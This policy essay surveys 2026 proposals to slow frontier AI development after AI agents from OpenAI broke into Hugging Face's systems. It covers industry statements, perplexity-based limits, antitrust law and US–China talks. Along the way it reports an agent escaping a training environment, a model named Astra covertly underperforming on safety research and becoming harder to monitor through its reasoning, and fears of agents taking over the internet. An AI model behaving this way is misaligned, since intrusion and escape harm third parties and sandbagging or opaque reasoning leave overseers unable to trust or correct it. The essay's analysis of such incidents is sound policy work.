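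The government's new interest also affected OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the company had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. So the US government can delay a frontier product quickly without a new law. But the tiers restricted only customers, not tests inside the company, where the July break-in began.

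### Calls that came before the break-in

The idea of a coordinated slowdown also predates July. On 4 June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The essay was mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic did not think this had happened yet, but Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code the company put into use.

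Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Under its conditions, well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and be able to check on one another. They would also need to agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Checking is especially hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that cheated could take the lead. Anthropic added that it could pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly change which company was ahead.

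OpenAI also wrote in June that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary. Before the break-in, then, both companies had already asked for some way to slow the field, so the break-in cannot be the only cause of their later proposals, although it may have made them more urgent.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal means to slow automated AI research, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

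The signatories were a small minority of staff, but many were senior. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes a count made that evening, which used LinkedIn's figures for each company's size.

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Prominent people from xAI were missing. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies.

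The statement concerns AI that speeds up AI research and does not mention the break-in. Anthropic cited its own June essay when endorsing it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The organisers had probably started before the break-in, because seven days is a short time to agree on a text with rival companies and collect more than 1,200 signatures. Nolan reported that the break-in seemed to have caused widespread alarm in the laboratories, and it may have persuaded some people to sign.

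Some critics thought the statement too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, objected to its opening line that a better future "is not guaranteed". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge was likely to collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by praising the commute. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought this was necessary to get so many people to sign. People who disagree about whether it is time to slow down can still support a statement about preparing to do so.

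Politicians connected their demands to the incidents more directly. On 4 August, Democratic congressman Gottheimer cited the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as proof that the country needed mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, press release, 2026). In September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). The sponsors had written their laws before July, so the incidents gave them a new argument for something they already wanted. Birkland found that focusing events usually work this way.

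### September: from an option to a demand

The best evidence that the break-in at Hugging Face changed a developer's position comes from Dario Amodei. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory safety tests, and Anthropic asked for the option to slow down. In September, Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He said he had changed his position because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the break-in.

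Amodei conceded that the incident had hurt nobody and cost little, but argued that a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The essay's timeline is a judgement and is not based on data. Amodei treated the break-in as a warning shot and urged every frontier company to act as if it had happened to them.

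The plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the sort of access employees have, much as some banks host government supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and it committed to doing so.

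In an early example from October, the evaluator METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this material could help its competitors. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The public must still take much of the assessment on trust, but it can now rely on a non-profit as well as the developer.

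OpenAI's position shifted too. On 9 September, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, set out the company's support for mandatory national rules and for four Californian bills, some of which it had previously declined to endorse (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities and did not cite an incident.

One of OpenAI's requests does apply directly to the break-in. Lehane wrote that a company should have to give prompt written notice to anyone whose security its models had breached. OpenAI published this one day before it emailed the Australian government about an intrusion that its staff had documented by 12 August. A legal deadline for notice would have been useful in that case.

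### Limits without a number

The most specific proposal for shared limits came on 30 November from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that no laboratory pass a limit without showing that its safeguards are good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

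OpenAI cited its own experience to argue for shared rules. It said that in September it had paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. This is one of the clearer links between an incident and a call for common limits. The request also suits OpenAI's commercial interests, as Meta's call for common child-safety measures suits Meta's.

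OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026). A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Its perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so the proposed limit would be a floor that developers could not go below until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

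Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three problems with using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

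The first and third problems arise because developers measure loss after pre-training but before reinforcement learning, when models learn much of how to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stop pre-training at the agreed perplexity and still make its model more capable through reinforcement learning. It would then rely more heavily on a stage that can introduce its own faults. For example, OpenAI found that Astra's covert underperformance on safety research grew during reinforcement learning.

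A simple example shows how a developer could game the measure. Models cut text into pieces before predicting it, and each developer chooses how.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces in a text of 1,000 characters | 250 | 200 |
| Average loss per piece | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Total loss for the text | 500 | 480 |

Developer B's model has a lower total loss, so it predicts the text slightly better. But B splits the text into bigger pieces, which are each harder to guess, so its perplexity makes the model look much weaker. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this, but a developer could still train less on the kind of text used in the test. A limit would give companies a reason to hide what their models can do, whereas benchmarks normally give them a reason to exaggerate it.

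In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed tracking other measures: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These relate more directly to the danger that both companies describe, but outsiders can check them only with access to the company.

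The two companies may disagree less than it seems. Both want limits that depend on safeguards, and OpenAI presents perplexity as one measure among several. Altman and Brockman also wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than earlier models were, so a limit based on that test might apply quite soon.

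### When competitors agree to stop

American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to a pause. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause could count as an agreement to limit output, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

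Courts may not accept safety as a defense in an antitrust case. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was too dangerous. Nicholas Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient in a case about AI, because AI's potential harms are catastrophic and would fall on people outside any transaction. But even if a company's lawyers expect to win, they have to consider years of litigation and the risk of triple damages.

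The legal risk depends on the form of the pause. A company that decides alone to pause runs little risk because it has made no agreement. If each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who can order all of them to pause, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement but still works like one. A formal agreement among the companies is the riskiest. The commitments, monitoring and penalties that make a pause effective are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement exists.

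Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, would have each laboratory adopt the common limits individually. This is probably safer legally, but companies can be sued even over public statements. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one.

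A general antitrust exemption could let companies use safety talks to fix prices or keep out newcomers. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies complying with it would not be conspiring with each other.

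### The lead over China

A law would bind developers in the United States, and many American officials and executives fear that China would use a pause to catch up. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public American ones in early December. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a three-month American pause could erase that lead. The real lead is probably larger, because American companies have stronger unreleased models. Chinese developers may also learn from American releases, in which case a pause would slow them too.

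An agreement with China would remove much of this worry, but it would need verification. The Council on Foreign Relations describes Anthropic's proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. Anthropic acknowledged in June that earlier missile agreements took decades of work on inspection and trust.

After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed this as a hotline for incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that an escaped agent is not a deliberate attack. China could reasonably have feared such an attack if July's agents had broken into a Chinese company. The hotline is a modest start, since it does not limit what anyone may build.

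Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned that agreement.

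### Washington after the incidents

President Trump's statements changed several times during the autumn.

| Date | Statement or decision | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Calls fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" | Associated Press |
| 4 October | Announces an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force" | Washington Examiner |
| Early November | Does not "mind guardrails" if they don't leave the US far behind China | Reuters |
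| 19 November | Says AI's "bad elements" need careful management but opposes "any form of robust regulation" | Bloomberg |

Trump moved from dismissing the danger to acknowledging part of it, but did not accept strict rules. The White House also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei wrote that it advocated outside evaluators inside AI companies, so the companies would still decide whether to admit them.

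The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used its existing powers. By mid-October, it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic thought the inquiry might force it to change how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The FTC began the inquiry in the summer, and its interest in incidents suggests that they helped prompt it. The agency can compel companies to hand over records that outsiders have not had. But like the states' suits against OpenAI, the inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive practices, not safety as such.

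In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. AI was a newly prominent issue, but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that it did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Candidates campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so the result is weak evidence of how voters regard rogue agents. To find that out, pollsters would have to ask the same question before and after July, or tell only some respondents about the break-in and compare the two groups' answers. Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

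| Step | Came after the July break-in? | What it required by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | Nothing, since the government lifted it on 30 June |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Yes | Nothing |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Yes | Anthropic's own promise |
| US–China incident channel | Yes | No limit on any developer |
| FTC subpoenas | Yes | Documents and testimony |
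| Limits proposed by Altman and Brockman | Yes | Nothing |

In the autumn, California began working towards mandatory standards for frontier developers, which may become the first binding requirements to result from the incidents.

### The case for slowing down together

Supporters of a coordinated slowdown argue that developers are in a race and no company wants to stop alone. Axios reported that about 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI, which makes a unilateral pause even harder to defend to shareholders. Felstead recalls that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause drew tens of thousands of signatures, yet no laboratory paused.

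Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone in a sustained way, so researchers had little to study. Current models show these behaviours, and Amodei argues that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. Amodei wants progress to slow while training continues, and in November rejected a complete stop, arguing that it was not feasible, would delay the benefits of AI and might let authoritarian states build it first.

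One objection is that extra time helps only if it produces good safety research, which Astra's covert underperformance makes less certain. Another is that a limit without inspections rewards whoever cheats. Supporters reply that this is a reason to build the means of inspection now. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for little more than that, and people who think a slowdown would be premature can also support its request.

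### Rules in place of pauses

Others want enforceable standards that always apply, so that nobody has to negotiate a pause in an emergency. Amodei's June essay proposes rules based on those for aviation. A qualified outside body would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that worsens the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights and report serious incidents promptly.

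The best argument for this approach is that it requires every developer to be cautious in order to do business. It also avoids the antitrust problem and slows a company only when its model fails, just as the FAA could ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash without asking Airbus to stop building aircraft.

Critics of giving governments the power to block AI models can cite the June order as a warning. Officials acted on a jailbreak that, by Anthropic's account, revealed only capabilities other models also had, and they did not publish their reasons. Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Amodei's proposal limits the power to the four dangers and calls for protection against political favouritism. A well-drafted law can make decisions less arbitrary, but regulators would still need reliable tests,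 which developers themselves lack.

Amodei's November proposals would also cover work done before a release. They would place evaluators inside companies and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Enforceable rules that include such limits would differ from a coordinated slowdown mainly in who imposes them.

### Institutions and resilience first

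In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep growing quickly, but they expect its effects to depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They therefore put institutional reform first and regard society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence.

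This position has a practical advantage, because repairing software protects people from any attacker, regardless of who built the model or whether China has signed an agreement. Repair also seems to be the weak point now. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws within weeks, and that defenders could not fix flaws as quickly as AI found them. The break-in offers some support for this position too, because Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

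Supporters of limits can reply that the July agents caused harm from inside a laboratory without any organisation having to adopt them, so slow adoption by businesses and schools offers no protection. Hugging Face is also a technology company with its own security staff, and many hospitals and local governments are less well defended. Kapoor and colleagues take automated AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. If it led to a very rapid increase in capabilities, institutions might have too little time to adapt. Otherwise, a slowdown would delay useful products and leave old weaknesses in place.

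### Fear and the interests of incumbents

The harshest critics doubt the companies' motives. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Strict rules may protect large companies, even those that complain about the cost, because they can afford auditors and lawyers that a new competitor cannot. Dramatic warnings also advertise how powerful a company's models are.

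The timing of Anthropic's June essay gave critics another reason for suspicion. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing the week before, after reaching a valuation of $965 billion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed to the same coincidence. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), objected on more technical grounds, arguing that a company that really wanted to slow recursive self-improvement would stop using its best model for frontier research while letting everyone else use it. He said Anthropic was doing the reverse, which kept the frontier moving and increased its own advantage.

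Lehane replied for OpenAI that the rules should cover only the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems, not start-ups. This answers part of the objection, but a new company that caught up with the leaders would face the full cost of the rules just as it began to compete with them. The answer to Howard is that a company without its best model might fall behind less careful rivals. Anthropic gave the same competitive argument for dropping its pledge to pause.

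Sacks made the accusation nine months before the break-in, when the danger that agents would attack other companies was easier to dismiss as speculation. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion independently and reported it to the police, so OpenAI did not invent it to attract attention. The companies' motives matter when legislators decide who writes the tests and which firms must take them, but those motives have much less bearing on whether the agents are dangerous, which investigators can establish from the logs.
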